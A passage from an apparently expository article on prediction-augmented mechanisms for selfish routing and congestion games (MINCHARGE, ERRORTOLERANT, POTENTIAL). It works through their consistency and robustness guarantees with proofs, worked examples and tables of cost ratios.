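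Christodoulou and colleagues state this result for all non-decreasing latencies, not just affine ones. The conditions concern the delay at and just above a single load on each machine. But modified latencies may not decrease, so a delay that has jumped to L must stay at least that high at every higher load. A designer who wants the optimum at a demand of 1 must therefore accept a delay of at least 1.25 on machine 1 at every load above 0.75, whatever the actual demand is.

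### MINCHARGE

The mechanism MINCHARGE raises delays as little as these conditions allow. The machines are numbered by their delay when empty, from lowest to highest. For affine latencies, a planner always uses machines 1 to k for some k, and machine k has the longest delay among them. Machine k and all later machines keep their original latencies. Each earlier machine keeps its original latency up to its planned load, then has a delay of L until its original latency reaches L, and follows its original latency after that.

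The flat part at L actually slopes upward very slightly. This slope rules out ties between machines, so the loads at equilibrium are unique. The guarantees for MINCHARGE therefore hold for every equilibrium, which makes them guarantees of PoA-consistency and PoA-robustness.

For the two machines and a forecast total load of 1, MINCHARGE changes the delay only on machine 1. The delay there equals the load x up to 0.75, is 1.25 until the load reaches 1.25, and equals x again after that.

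| Demand | Loads with MINCHARGE (machine 1, machine 2) | Ratio with MINCHARGE | Ratio without a mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75, 0 | 1.059 | 1.059 |
| 0.9 | 0.75, 0.15 | 1.007 | 1.110 |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1 | 1.143 |
| just above 1 | just above 0.75, 0.25 | 1.429 | 1.143 |
| 1.2 | 0.95, 0.25 | 1.255 | 1.105 |
| 1.5 | 1.25, 0.25 | 1.071 | 1.071 |

The leap just above 1 occurs when slightly more work arrives than forecast. On machine 2, the extra work would push the delay past 1.25, while the delay on machine 1 just above its threshold is 1.25, so the extra work goes to machine 1. This raises the delay from 0.75 to 1.25 for the three quarters of jobs already there. The total delay rises from 0.875 to 1.25, which is 10/7 of the optimum. All jobs continue to wait 1.25 until the demand reaches 1.5, when selfish jobs would wait that long even without the mechanism.

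With more machines, several delays jump together. If a third machine has latency x + 2 and the forecast is 2, the planned loads are about 1.17, 0.67 and 0.17, with delays of 1.17, 1.67 and 2.17, so MINCHARGE sets a jump to 2.17 on both machines 1 and 2. If slightly more work arrives, it pushes one machine past its threshold. The tiny slope then makes the other machine slightly more attractive, and that machine passes its threshold too. Every job waits 2.17, compared with 1.5 without a mechanism. The ratio rises from 1 to 1.53, and the raised delays apply until demand reaches 3.5.

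### Why the cost is at most twice the optimum

Christodoulou and colleagues proved that MINCHARGE is 2-robust for affine latencies on any number of parallel machines. The proof treats forecasts that are too high and those that are too low as separate cases.

If the demand is at most r̄, no machine exceeds its planned load, so no job incurs a raised delay. The thresholds can still change where jobs go, but an optimal assignment for the smaller demand also stays within them. Every machine with less load than in that optimum therefore still has room at its original delay, and no job gains by moving there. The proof of the 4/3 bound for the game without a mechanism uses only this property, so the ratio is at most 4/3 here too.

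If the demand is above r̄, there is a range in which every job waits L, give or take the tiny slope. (If the slowest planned machine has a constant delay, it absorbs all the extra work and no threshold gives way, so the cost is no higher than this.) The range ends when the original delays at equilibrium reach L, and beyond it the mechanism has no effect, so the ratio is at most 4/3 again. Within the range the ratio is

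r·L / C(r),

where C(r) is the optimal cost for demand r. The average delay in the optimal assignment, C(r)/r, grows with demand. The ratio is therefore highest right at the start of the range, just above the forecast.

That leaves only the ratio r̄·L/C(r̄) to bound. In the optimal assignment for r̄, all the machines in use have the same marginal cost, 2aᵢf̄ᵢ + bᵢ. This marginal cost is at least L, because it is at least the delay on the slowest machine, which is L. The delay on each machine in use, aᵢf̄ᵢ + bᵢ, is at least half the marginal cost, so every job has a delay of at least L/2. The optimal cost is therefore at least r̄·L/2, and the ratio is at most 2.

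The ratio r̄·L/C(r̄) also appears in older work on tolls. A constant toll on each machine can enforce the planned loads at a known demand, and if the toll is a delay that counts toward the cost, every job has a total cost of L. Christodoulou and colleagues point out that George Karakostas and Stavros Kolliopoulos had already found a price of anarchy of 2 for such tolls in 2004, with affine latencies and a fixed demand. MINCHARGE adds no such delay when demand equals the forecast, but does as soon as demand exceeds it.

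### No 1-consistent mechanism does better

Putting a different delay above the threshold cannot improve on 2. Christodoulou and colleagues showed this using a forecast of 1 and two machines with latencies x and 2x + 2 − ε, where ε is a tiny positive number. The planner then puts almost all the load on machine 1 and a tiny amount on machine 2, where the delay is about 2. So L is about 2, although the optimal cost is about 1.

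Any 1-consistent mechanism must hold machine 1 at a load of about 1 until machine 2 becomes slow enough for jobs to cross the threshold. If machine 2 has load y at that point, its delay is 2 + 2y. The delay above the threshold on machine 1 must be at least as high, or jobs would have crossed earlier. All 1 + y units of work therefore wait at least 2(1 + y), for a total delay of at least 2(1 + y)². Under the original delays, putting everything on machine 1 would give a total delay of only (1 + y)². The ratio is at least 2 for every y, so making the jump larger does not help. If the jump is so large that no work ever crosses, machine 2 takes all the extra work and the ratio approaches 3 as demand grows.

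According to the later paper on general games by Christodoulou and colleagues, the version published in 2026 extends these results to polynomial latencies. For polynomials of degree d with non-negative coefficients, the guarantee becomes d + 1, which is again the best possible for a mechanism under which every equilibrium is optimal when the forecast is right. The factor d + 1 follows from the proof outline above. A machine's marginal cost, ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x), is at most d + 1 times its delay for such polynomials, so every job in the optimal assignment waits at least L/(d + 1). The bad instance generalises to latencies xᵈ and (d + 1)(1 + x)ᵈ, with the second again slightly lower. When y units are on machine 2, every job that arrives waits at least (d + 1)(1 + y)ᵈ, which is d + 1 times the delay if all of them were on machine 1. For degree 4 the guarantee is 5, compared with a price of anarchy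 of about 2.15 when the designer does nothing.

There is little reason to use a mechanism on the instance with latencies x and 2x + 2. Without one, the total delay of selfish jobs is never more than 12/11 of the optimum. At the predicted load, selfish jobs all choose machine 1, which is nearly optimal. The designer risks doubling the total delay to remove an inefficiency that is practically zero.

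The same imbalance appears in milder form on the machines with latencies x and x + 1:

| Forecast | Ratio at the forecast without a mechanism | Ratio just above the forecast with MINCHARGE |
|---|---|---|
| just above 0.5 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 0.75 | 1.059 | 1.588 |
| 1 | 1.143 | 1.429 |
| 1.5 | 1.071 | 1.286 |
| 2 | 1.043 | 1.217 |

The middle column shows what the designer can gain when the forecast is right, and the last column shows the outcome if demand slightly exceeds the forecast. The worst forecast is the one at which a planner has just started to use machine 2, because machine 2's delay is already 1 while jobs on machine 1 wait 0.5.

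A designer can lower the worst-case ratio by giving up exact optimality at the forecast. Suppose the designer leaves the delays unchanged whenever selfish jobs would come within 5% of the optimum at the forecast, and uses MINCHARGE otherwise. On these two machines, MINCHARGE then applies only to forecasts above about 0.72, and the worst ratio at any demand falls from 2 to about 1.61. The lower bound of 2 therefore depends on requiring a ratio of exactly 1 when the forecast is correct.

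### Guessing too low costs more than guessing too high

With a forecast of 1, the mechanism's ratio on the two machines is 1.007 when the demand is 0.9 and 1.335 when it is 1.1. Without a mechanism, the ratios would be 1.110 and 1.121. If those two demands are equally likely, the mechanism raises the average ratio from about 1.12 to 1.17, although the forecast is right on average and never off by more than about 10%.

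A forecast that is too high can never make MINCHARGE worse than no mechanism, for any number of affine machines. The thresholds hold back work only on machines that have reached their planned load, where the marginal cost has risen to its level in the optimal assignment for r̄. That work goes instead to machines below their planned loads, where the marginal cost is lower, so the redirection can only reduce the total delay. If the forecast is far too high, no machine reaches its threshold and the jobs behave as if there were no mechanism.

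A forecast that is too low makes jobs cross the thresholds, and the ratio is highest when the forecast is only slightly too low. A forecast that is right on average will be slightly too low about half the time, so a MINCHARGE designer who uses it unadjusted will often trigger the jump.

One remedy is to inflate the forecast. If the designer expects a demand of 1 but sets MINCHARGE for 1.1, the planned loads are 0.8 and 0.3 and the raised delay is 1.3. The ratios are then:

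| Demand | MINCHARGE set for 1 | MINCHARGE set for 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.007 | 1.027 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.006 |
| 1.1 | 1.335 | 1 |
| just above 1.1 | 1.335 | 1.388 |

The cost at the expected demand rises by 0.6%, in exchange for protection against demand up to 10% higher than expected. The mechanism therefore narrowly misses 1-consistency with respect to the real forecast.

The asymmetry disappears if the slowest machine in the plan has a constant delay, as in Pigou's network. In that network, MINCHARGE sets the same jump, at a load of 0.5, for every forecast above 0.5, and this jump is right whatever the actual demand is.

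### Moving the jump away from the forecast

MINCHARGE fails when the total load slightly exceeds the forecast because the delay above the threshold, L, equals the delay on the slowest machine at the forecast load. Any extra work on that machine therefore makes jobs prefer to cross the threshold. Christodoulou and colleagues' second mechanism, ERRORTOLERANT, leaves room for extra work by raising the jump in delay.

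The designer chooses an error limit η̄, the largest excess of demand over the forecast that should not set off a jump. The thresholds stay at the planned loads. The new raised delay on machines 1 to k − 1 is L(η̄), the delay reached when the planned load of machine k plus η̄ spreads selfishly over machines k and later with their original latencies. If demand exceeds the forecast by at most η̄, machines k and later take all the extra work, and no other machine passes its threshold.

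Christodoulou and colleagues extended their first characterisation to show that any mechanism that is 1-consistent and error-tolerant up to η̄ must raise the delay just above each threshold to at least the delay that machines k and later would reach with the full excess. If the delay were lower on some machine, jobs would cross its threshold before the excess reached η̄. The modified latencies must also be continuous over the loads that the machines can have when the error is at most η̄.

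With η̄ = 0, ERRORTOLERANT is the same as MINCHARGE. As η̄ grows without limit, it becomes a permanent cap, like the one a designer certain of the demand would install.

Suppose again that the forecast is 1 and the machines have delays x and x + 1, but the error limit is now 0.2. Machine 2 should be able to take 0.45 units, at which its delay is 1.45, so machine 1's delay jumps to 1.45 at a load of 0.75.

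| Demand | No mechanism | MINCHARGE | ERRORTOLERANT, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.110 | 1.007 | 1.007 |
| 1 | 1.143 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.121 | 1.335 | 1.005 |
| 1.2 | 1.105 | 1.255 | 1.017 |
| just above 1.2 | 1.105 | 1.255 | 1.456 |
| 1.5 | 1.071 | 1.071 | 1.243 |
| 1.9 | 1.048 | 1.048 | 1.048 |

At a demand of 1.2 the loads are 0.75 and 0.45, and the total delay is 1.215 against an optimum of 1.195. The loss is small because it grows with the square of the error. For affine latencies, if an assignment uses only machines the planner would use, its total delay exceeds the optimum by the sum over machines of the slope aᵢ times the squared difference between its load and the planner's. The planner would put loads of 0.85 and 0.35 on the machines, which differ from the actual loads by 0.1 each, so the excess delay is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. In general, for latencies x and ax + b and a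 demand that exceeds the forecast by η, the planner would send a share a/(a + 1) of the extra work to machine 1, while the mechanism sends none, so the excess delay is a²η²/(a + 1).

For many machines, Christodoulou and colleagues prove a similar bound. While the error η stays within the limit, the cost exceeds the optimum by at most η²(a_max + a_k), where a_max is the steepest slope of any machine and a_k is the slope of machine k. They then replace the optimal cost with a lower bound that depends only on the latencies and η. The resulting upper bound on the ratio equals 1 at η = 0 but is loose for large errors. For the two machines with an error of 0.2, it is 1.067, while the true ratio is 1.017.

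Suppose the demand in this example is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2. The average total delay is then about 12% above the average optimum without a mechanism, about 20% above it with MINCHARGE and under 1% above it with ERRORTOLERANT. MINCHARGE is therefore the worst choice for this kind of forecast error, although it has the stronger worst-case guarantee.

### What the error limit costs

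Once the demand exceeds the forecast by more than η̄, jobs cross the thresholds, and every job waits L(η̄) instead of L. A wider limit therefore makes the jump rarer but larger, and its effect persists up to a higher demand. For the two machines and a forecast of 1:

| Error limit | Delay after the jump | Ratio at the edge of the limit | Ratio just beyond it | Demand at which the mechanism stops mattering |
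|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.429 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 1.005 | 1.442 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.45 | 1.017 | 1.456 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.071 | 1.500 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.174 | 1.565 | 3.5 |

The peak rises slowly in this example, so a modest limit does little harm. A limit above 0.5 makes no sense here, because once demand reaches 1.5, holding machine 1 at 0.75 is worse than leaving the jobs alone, even though no job has crossed the threshold.

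How wide the limit should be depends on how often demand exceeds it. With a limit of 0.2, a demand of 1.3 has a cost of 1.885, compared with 1.495 without a mechanism. If demand is spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.2, within the limit, the mechanism lowers the cost by about 0.097 on average. The increase at 1.3 is about four times this reduction, so the mechanism lowers the average cost as long as such a demand occurs less than about one time in five.

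An alternative is again to inflate the forecast, for example by setting MINCHARGE for a demand of 1.2. Its cost is then about 2.8% above the optimum on average over the same range, which is worse than ERRORTOLERANT. But if demand rises just above 1.2, its ratio is 1.36, compared with 1.46 for ERRORTOLERANT, because the plan for 1.2 puts more work on machine 1 and so needs a smaller jump. Inflating the forecast is therefore better unless large excesses are very rare.

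Apart from a starting delay that both machines share, which can only improve the ratios, any pair of affine machines can be rescaled to the latencies x and ax + b. For these latencies, Christodoulou and colleagues found the exact robustness of ERRORTOLERANT over all forecasts and error limits:

max{2, 1 + a}.

Both numbers come from a forecast of b/2, the load at which the planner is about to open machine 2. With a tiny error limit, the mechanism behaves like MINCHARGE and the ratio is close to 2. With a very large limit, machine 1 stays at b/2 while machine 2 takes nearly all the work, until the load exceeds the forecast by η̄ and every job waits aη̄ + b. The total is then roughly aη̄², while a planner who split the work could reduce it to about aη̄²/(a + 1), so the ratio is 1 + a.

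If machine 2 is no steeper than machine 1 (a is at most 1), any error limit keeps the worst ratio within the guarantee of 2. When a is below 2, a moderate limit can improve on MINCHARGE in the worst case. For the machines x and x + 1 with a forecast of 0.5, the worst ratio is 2 with no error limit and about 1.71 with a limit of 0.7. By the time jobs cross the threshold, the optimal cost has grown by more than the raised delay has.

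The mechanism performs much worse when the second machine's latency is steep. Suppose the latencies are x and 9x + 1, so that machine 2 has a ninth of the capacity of machine 1, the forecast is just above 0.5, and the error limit is 0.2. At a demand of 0.7, machine 2 has to take 0.2 units and its delay is 2.8. The ratio is 1.67 even though the error is still within the limit, and beyond the limit it jumps to about 4. At the same demand, the ratio would be 1.44 with MINCHARGE and 1.008 without a mechanism. Error tolerance guarantees that the ratio changes continuously from 1 as the error grows, but not that it stays near 1, and on these machines it grows so fast that the guarantee is worth very little. Without a mechanism, the total delay of selfish jobs on this pair never exceeds 1.026 times the optimum, so a sensible designer would not use one here.

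For any number of affine machines, the guarantee at every demand is

2 + 2η̄·a_k/b_k,

where machine k, with latency a_k·x + b_k, is the slowest one in the plan. The proof follows the one for MINCHARGE. Just beyond the limit, every job waits at most L + a_k·η̄, which is the delay on machine k if it takes the whole excess alone. In the optimal assignment for the forecast, every job waits at least L/2, and L is at least b_k. Dividing gives the bound.

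The fraction η̄·a_k/b_k is the extra delay that the tolerated excess could cause on machine k, divided by that machine's delay when empty. If the fraction is 10%, the guarantee rises from 2 to 2.2. In the running example, with a forecast of 1 and a limit of 0.2, the guarantee is 2.4, while the ratio actually peaks at 1.456. The guarantee grows indefinitely with η̄, unlike the exact bound for two machines. It is weakest when the delay of the slowest machine in the plan rises steeply with load or is short when the machine is empty. If the designer can choose which machine absorbs the unexpected work, perhaps by adding spare capacity, the best choice is one whose delay hardly depends on its load.

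## General congestion games: a mechanism with an adjustable degree of trust

MINCHARGE and ERRORTOLERANT suit parallel machines, where each job picks one machine. In a road network, a route consists of several links, and drivers with different origins and destinations share some of them, so raising the delay on one link affects many groups of drivers. For such games, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026) propose POTENTIAL, a mechanism that covers atomic and non-atomic congestion games in which every latency is a polynomial of degree at most d with non-negative coefficients.

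The designer chooses a confidence parameter β between 1 and d + 1. At β = 1 the mechanism ignores the forecast and leaves all delays as they are. At β = d + 1 it achieves the optimal cost when the forecast is exactly right, at least in one equilibrium. By choosing a value in between, the designer gives up some of that gain for a better guarantee when the forecast is wrong. The construction combines two older ideas, potential functions and approximate equilibria.

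### Potential functions

Suppose the players of an atomic game enter one at a time, and each incurs the delay on its resources at the moment it enters. On a resource with latency ℓ and x users, these delays add up to ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(x). The potential, Φ, is the sum of these totals over all resources. Rosenthal (1973) used it in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* to prove that every such game has an equilibrium.

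The order of entry does not affect the sum, so any player can be treated as the last to enter. When that player moves, its costs on the new resources replace its costs on the old ones in the sum, so the potential changes by exactly as much as the player's own cost. An assignment with the lowest possible potential must be an equilibrium, because any move that lowered a player's cost would also lower the potential.

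For example, take four equal jobs and two machines. The delay on machine 1 is the number of jobs there, and the delay on machine 2 is that number plus 4. (These are the machines with latencies x and x + 1 for jobs of size 1/4, with all delays multiplied by 4.)

| Jobs on machine 1, machine 2 | Potential | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 | 16 |
| 3, 1 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 = 11 | 14 |
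| 2, 2 | 1 + 2 + 5 + 6 = 14 | 16 |

If the job on machine 2 joins the other three on machine 1, its delay falls from 5 to 4 and the potential falls from 11 to 10. The potential is lowest when all the jobs share machine 1, but the total delay is lowest when one of them uses machine 2.

In a non-atomic game, the sum becomes the area under the latency curve from 0 to the resource's load. This version goes back to Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1955). If the latencies are continuous and never decrease, the equilibria are exactly the assignments that minimise this potential. For an affine latency ax + b and load f, the area is af²/2 + bf, while the total delay is af² + bf. The potential counts the delay from congestion at half its weight, so an assignment that minimises it crowds the resources that are fast when empty.

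### Approximate equilibria

In a β-approximate equilibrium, no player's cost is more than β times what it would be after a move. With β = 1 this is an ordinary equilibrium. Higher values of β admit more assignments, including some with a lower total delay. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008), in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, worked out how good the best of them must be when latencies are affine. For non-atomic games, they adjusted the potential to the sum over all resources of

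af²/2 + bf/β.

At β = 1 this is the usual potential. At β = 2 it is half the total delay, so the optimal assignment minimises it.

The minimiser is always a β-approximate equilibrium. Shifting a little flow to another route cannot lower the adjusted potential, so the sum of af + b/β along a route in use is at most the sum along any alternative. The real delay af + b is between 1 and β times af + b/β, so the real delay on a route in use is at most β times the delay on any alternative.

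On the machines with latencies x and x + 1 and a demand of 1, the minimiser puts 1/2 + 1/(2β) on machine 1. With β = 1.5, the loads are 5/6 and 1/6, so jobs on machine 2 wait 7/6, which is 1.4 times as long as jobs on machine 1.

Bounding the minimiser's cost takes only a few lines. Let f be its loads and g the optimal loads. Because small shifts of flow do not lower the adjusted potential, the sum of f(af + b/β) over the resources is at most the sum of g(af + b/β). Also, fg ≤ βf²/4 + g²/β for any f and g. Substituting this gives

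sum of [(1 − β/4)·af² + bf/β] ≤ C(g)/β,

where C is the total delay. For β between 1 and 2, 1/β is at least 1 − β/4, so the left side is at least (1 − β/4)·C(f). The cost of the minimiser is therefore at most 4/((4 − β)β) times the optimum. This factor is 4/3 for β = 1 and 1 for β = 2.

Pigou's network shows that the bound is exact. Suppose machine 1 has latency x, machine 2 has constant latency β, and the demand is 1. The minimiser puts all the demand on machine 1, for a total latency of 1. The planner puts β/2 there, for a total latency of β(4 − β)/4.

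In atomic games, too, the optimum is always a 2-approximate equilibrium when latencies are affine, and no factor below 2 works for every game. Suppose ten players choose between a machine with latency just under 19x and one with latency x. In the optimal assignment, one player uses the steep machine and waits almost 19. If that player switched to the other machine, all ten players would be on it and the wait would be only 10.

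### Building the mechanism

Real drivers will not stay on a route that takes 1.4 times as long as another. POTENTIAL raises delays so that the approximate equilibrium becomes an exact one. It has four steps:

1. Replace each latency ℓ with an inflated latency h that depends on β. For affine latencies in non-atomic games, h(x) = βax + b.
2. Find the assignment of the predicted demand that minimises the potential of the inflated latencies.
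3. Use the load on each resource in this assignment as the resource's threshold.
4. Keep the original latency up to the threshold, and apply the inflated latency above it.

Christodoulou and colleagues call the rule in the last step THRESHOLD. It works with any thresholds and any inflated latencies at least as high as the originals. POTENTIAL is THRESHOLD with the choices from the first three steps. For affine latencies, the potential in step 2 is β times the adjusted potential above, so the two have the same minimiser.

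With a forecast of 1, the two machines with latencies x and x + 1 get these thresholds:

| β | Threshold on machine 1 | Delay there, at and just above the threshold | Threshold on machine 2 | Delay there, at and just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.833 | 0.833, 1.25 | 0.167 | 1.167, 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75, 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25, 1.5 |

At β = 2, the inflated latency 2ax + b equals the marginal cost. POTENTIAL applies it only above the thresholds, so when demand is exactly 1, no job faces it and the total is 0.875, which is optimal.

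For polynomials of higher degree d in non-atomic games, the mechanism multiplies the coefficient of each power xᵏ by k + 1 or by β, whichever is smaller. When β = d + 1, the factor is k + 1 for every power, so h is again the marginal cost.

### Why the planned assignment is stable

The modified game's potential is the sum of the areas under the modified latency curves. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that the planned assignment is an equilibrium by showing that it also minimises this potential.

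If the predicted demand moves from the planned assignment to any other, the load added to a resource lies above its threshold, so the modified and inflated potentials both rise there by the area under h. On a resource that loses load, the modified potential falls by the area under ℓ, while the inflated potential falls by the area under h, which is at least as large. The modified potential therefore rises in total by at least as much as the inflated one. The inflated potential cannot fall, because the planned assignment minimises it, so the modified potential cannot fall either.

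In the planned assignment every load is exactly at its threshold, where the original latency still applies, so the equilibrium has the same cost as under the original latencies. With a correct forecast, the planned assignment has the cost ratio that Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis proved for the best β-approximate equilibrium, so POTENTIAL is 4/((4 − β)β)-consistent for non-atomic jobs and affine latencies. On the two machines the ratio is 8/7 for β = 1, about 1.016 for β = 1.5, and 1 for β = 2.

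The same argument works for atomic games, with sums in place of areas. The inflated latency for affine delays is then βax + b − (β − 1)a. The subtracted term accounts for the delay that a player itself adds when it joins a resource. In the example with four jobs and β = 2, the thresholds are 3 and 1. A fourth job on machine 1 would wait 2·4 − 1 = 7, so the job on machine 2 stays there and waits 5. The total is the optimal 14 instead of 16.

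For atomic affine games, the consistency is (√3 + 1)/(√3 + β − 1), a bound that also comes from Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis. It is about 1.577 at β = 1, which equals the price of stability without a mechanism, and falls to 1 at β = 2. The atomic version of POTENTIAL requires players of equal size. If sizes differ, the game may have no equilibrium without randomisation. *A Unifying Approximate Potential for Weighted Congestion Games* (2020) studies assignments for such games that are approximately stable and close to the optimal cost.

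### When the forecast is wrong

On the two machines with a forecast of 1, the ratios at different demands are:

| Demand | β = 1 (no change) | β = 1.5 | β = 2 | MINCHARGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.110 | 1.049 | 1.007 | 1.007 |
| 1 | 1.143 | 1.016 | 1 | 1 |
| just above 1 | 1.143 | 1.429 | 1.714 | 1.429 |
| 1.1 | 1.121 | 1.415 | 1.709 | 1.335 |
| 1.5 | 1.071 | 1.393 | 1.714 | 1.071 |
| 10 | 1.002 | 1.458 | 1.913 | 1.002 |

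When demand passes 1, both machines exceed their thresholds, and every job waits 1.25 with β = 1.5 or 1.5 with β = 2. The jump is as sudden as under MINCHARGE. But MINCHARGE has no effect once demand reaches 1.5, while POTENTIAL keeps inflating latencies at all higher demands, so its ratio approaches β as demand grows. MINCHARGE is the better choice on these machines for both values of β, but POTENTIAL offers a guarantee for games where jobs use several resources at once.

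Christodoulou and colleagues prove that POTENTIAL is 2β-robust for affine latencies, in both atomic and non-atomic games. Their proof squeezes the modified potential between two costs. Let C be the total delay under the original latencies and Ĉ the total under the modified ones. For non-atomic jobs, the two halves of the argument are:

- The modified potential of any assignment is at most C. On a resource with load f, it is at most the area under h, which is βaf²/2 + bf. Since β is at most 2, this is no more than af² + bf.
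- The modified potential is at least Ĉ/(2β). It is at least the area under the original latency, which is at least half the load times the original delay. The original delay is at least 1/β times the modified one.

The assignment with the lowest modified potential at the actual demand has a cost Ĉ of at most 2β times that potential. That potential is no higher than the modified potential of the optimal assignment, which is at most the optimal cost. The ratio of Ĉ to the optimal cost is therefore at most 2β. This argument doesn't use the forecast, so the bound holds however wrong the forecast is.

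The second half of the argument is wasteful if the demand is far above the forecast. It treats the whole load as if it lay under the original latency curve, although the original latency applies only up to the threshold. Christodoulou and colleagues therefore define η as the largest ratio of threshold to load among the resources that have exceeded their thresholds, and improve the factor to

2 / (1 − (1 − 1/β)η).

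With β = 2, the guarantee is 4 if some load is just past its threshold, 2.67 if every load past its threshold is at least twice that threshold, and close to 2 if these loads are many times their thresholds. On the two machines at a demand of 10, η is 0.75/5.25 = 1/7, so the bound is 2.15, compared with an actual ratio of 1.91. As demand grows, the bound falls and the actual ratio rises, and both approach 2.

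In an atomic game, one unexpected player can cause a similar jump. If a fifth job arrives in the four-job example with β = 2, its delay would be 7 on either machine, and there are two equilibria. With three jobs on machine 1 and two on machine 2, the total delay is 9 + 14 = 23. With four on machine 1 and one on machine 2, it is 28 + 5 = 33. The optimum is 21, and without the mechanism the equilibria for five jobs have total delays of 21 and 25.

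Both equilibria have a modified potential of 18, so both minimise it. The robustness guarantee covers the worse of them, because it is defined using the highest-cost minimiser when there is a tie.

### Guarantees for every equilibrium

The consistency and robustness guarantees for POTENTIAL apply only to equilibria that minimise a potential. The jobs may reach a worse equilibrium, even in non-atomic games, because the mechanism makes the delay functions discontinuous.

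For non-atomic jobs and affine latencies, Christodoulou and colleagues prove a PoA-robustness of 4/(4 − β²) for β up to √2 and of β² for larger β. At an equilibrium, no job can shorten its delay by moving to its route in the optimal assignment, and the delay after such a move is at most the inflated latency at the current loads. With equilibrium loads f and optimal loads g, summing over all jobs gives

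Ĉ(f) ≤ sum of (βaf + b)·g.

Since fg ≤ βf²/4 + g²/β, the right side is at most (β²/4)·Ĉ(f) + C(g), where C(g) is the optimal cost. Rearranging bounds the ratio Ĉ(f)/C(g) by 4/(4 − β²). For β above √2, the inequality fg ≤ f²/(2β) + βg²/2 gives a better bound. It implies Ĉ(f) ≤ Ĉ(f)/2 + (β²/2)·C(g), so the ratio is at most β².

The following table collects the guarantees for affine latencies:

| β | Non-atomic consistency | Non-atomic robustness | Non-atomic PoA-robustness | Atomic consistency | Atomic robustness | Atomic PoA-robustness |
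|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 | 2 | 1.333 | 1.577 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1.25 | 1.164 | 2.5 | 1.641 | 1.378 | 2.5 | 3.18 |
| 1.5 | 1.067 | 3 | 2.25 | 1.224 | 3 | 4.04 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6.25 |

In the non-atomic columns, the bound for all equilibria is smaller than the bound for selected equilibria, except at β = 2, where they are equal. Potential minimisers are equilibria, so the smaller bound also applies to them, and the 2β bound adds nothing for affine non-atomic games. It does matter for atomic games and steeper latencies.

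With β = √2, every equilibrium has a cost of at most twice the optimum at any demand, and at least one equilibrium is within 9.4% of the optimum when the forecast is right. On parallel machines, MINCHARGE guarantees the same factor of 2 and achieves the optimal cost when the forecast is right. The designer accepts the 9.4% gap in exchange for a mechanism that works in any non-atomic affine game.

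The table has no column for PoA-consistency because POTENTIAL guarantees little about the other equilibria, even with a perfect forecast. A good test is the game with three players and six resources used to prove that the atomic price of anarchy is 5/2. Each player chooses between a pair of resources and a triple, and in the optimum all three take their pairs.

With β = 2 and a correct forecast, every resource gets a threshold of 1 and a delay of 2x − 1 above it. All three players taking their pairs is an equilibrium at the original cost, as promised. If all three take their triples instead, each player shares each of two resources with one other player and has the third to itself, so its delay is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. Switching to its pair would make it third on one resource and second on the other, for a delay of 5 + 3 = 8. The triples are therefore still an equilibrium, and their cost is now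 3.5 times the optimum instead of 2.5 times. For general β, each player's delay in this equilibrium is 2β + 3, so more trust in a correct forecast makes it worse.

An operator might avoid such outcomes by announcing the planned routes, since no player gains by being the only one to deviate. The mechanism itself does not guide players to the good equilibrium. Requiring every equilibrium to be optimal at the forecast would rule out any finite robustness in general games.

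### Steeper latencies

For non-atomic games with latencies of degree d, the consistency is

1 / (β·(1 − (d/(d + 1))·(β/(d + 1))^(1/d))),

and the robustness is β(d + 1). The PoA-robustness is β^(d+1) once β reaches (d + 1)^(1/(d+1)). For smaller β it is 1/(1 − β·(d/(d + 1))·(β/(d + 1))^(1/d)). The refinement for demands far above the thresholds carries over with d + 1 in place of 2. For degree 4, the guarantees are:

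| β | Consistency | Robustness | PoA-robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 5 | 2.15 |
| 1.25 | 1.84 | 6.25 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 10 | 32 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 15 | 243 |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 3,125 |

Most of the gain comes from the first increases in β above 1. Raising β from 1 to 2 lowers the consistency from 2.15 to 1.37. Going from 3 to 5 removes only the last 13%, but it raises the robustness from 15 to 25 and multiplies the bound for the worst equilibrium by about 13. With such steep delays, full trust is hard to justify unless the designer has very good reason to believe the forecast. At low β, the bound for every equilibrium is again tighter than the one specific to potential minimisers, so a cautious designer who sets β = 1.25 is guaranteed a factor of 3.41.

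In atomic games of degree d, the consistency is (d + 1)/β and the robustness is β(d + 1). The consistency bound comes from *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2018). The inflated potential of a term axᵏ is now a weighted average of axᵏ⁺¹, which is the term's share of the total delay, and axᵏ. The weight on axᵏ⁺¹ grows with β and reaches 100% at β = d + 1, where minimising the potential means minimising the total delay.

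These guarantees require β to be at least 2(d + 1)/(d + 3), about 1.43 for degree 4, so that the inflated latency is never below the original. For degree 4 and this minimum β, the consistency is 3.5 and the robustness about 7.1. Without a mechanism, the price of stability also grows in proportion to d. A correct forecast therefore improves the guarantee for a good equilibrium by a factor of about β, and a wrong one weakens it by about as much.

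The bounds for the worst equilibrium are much larger in atomic games. The PoA-robustness is at most φ^(d+1), where d is the degree and φ is the positive solution of φ^(d+1) = β(φ + 1)^d. For d = 4 and β = 5, this is about 33,000. The price of anarchy for degree 4 is in the hundreds even without a mechanism, so the worst-equilibrium guarantees are too weak to be useful in either case. However, all these bounds depend only on the degree and β, not on the number of players or the size of the network.

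### Forecasting the whole pattern

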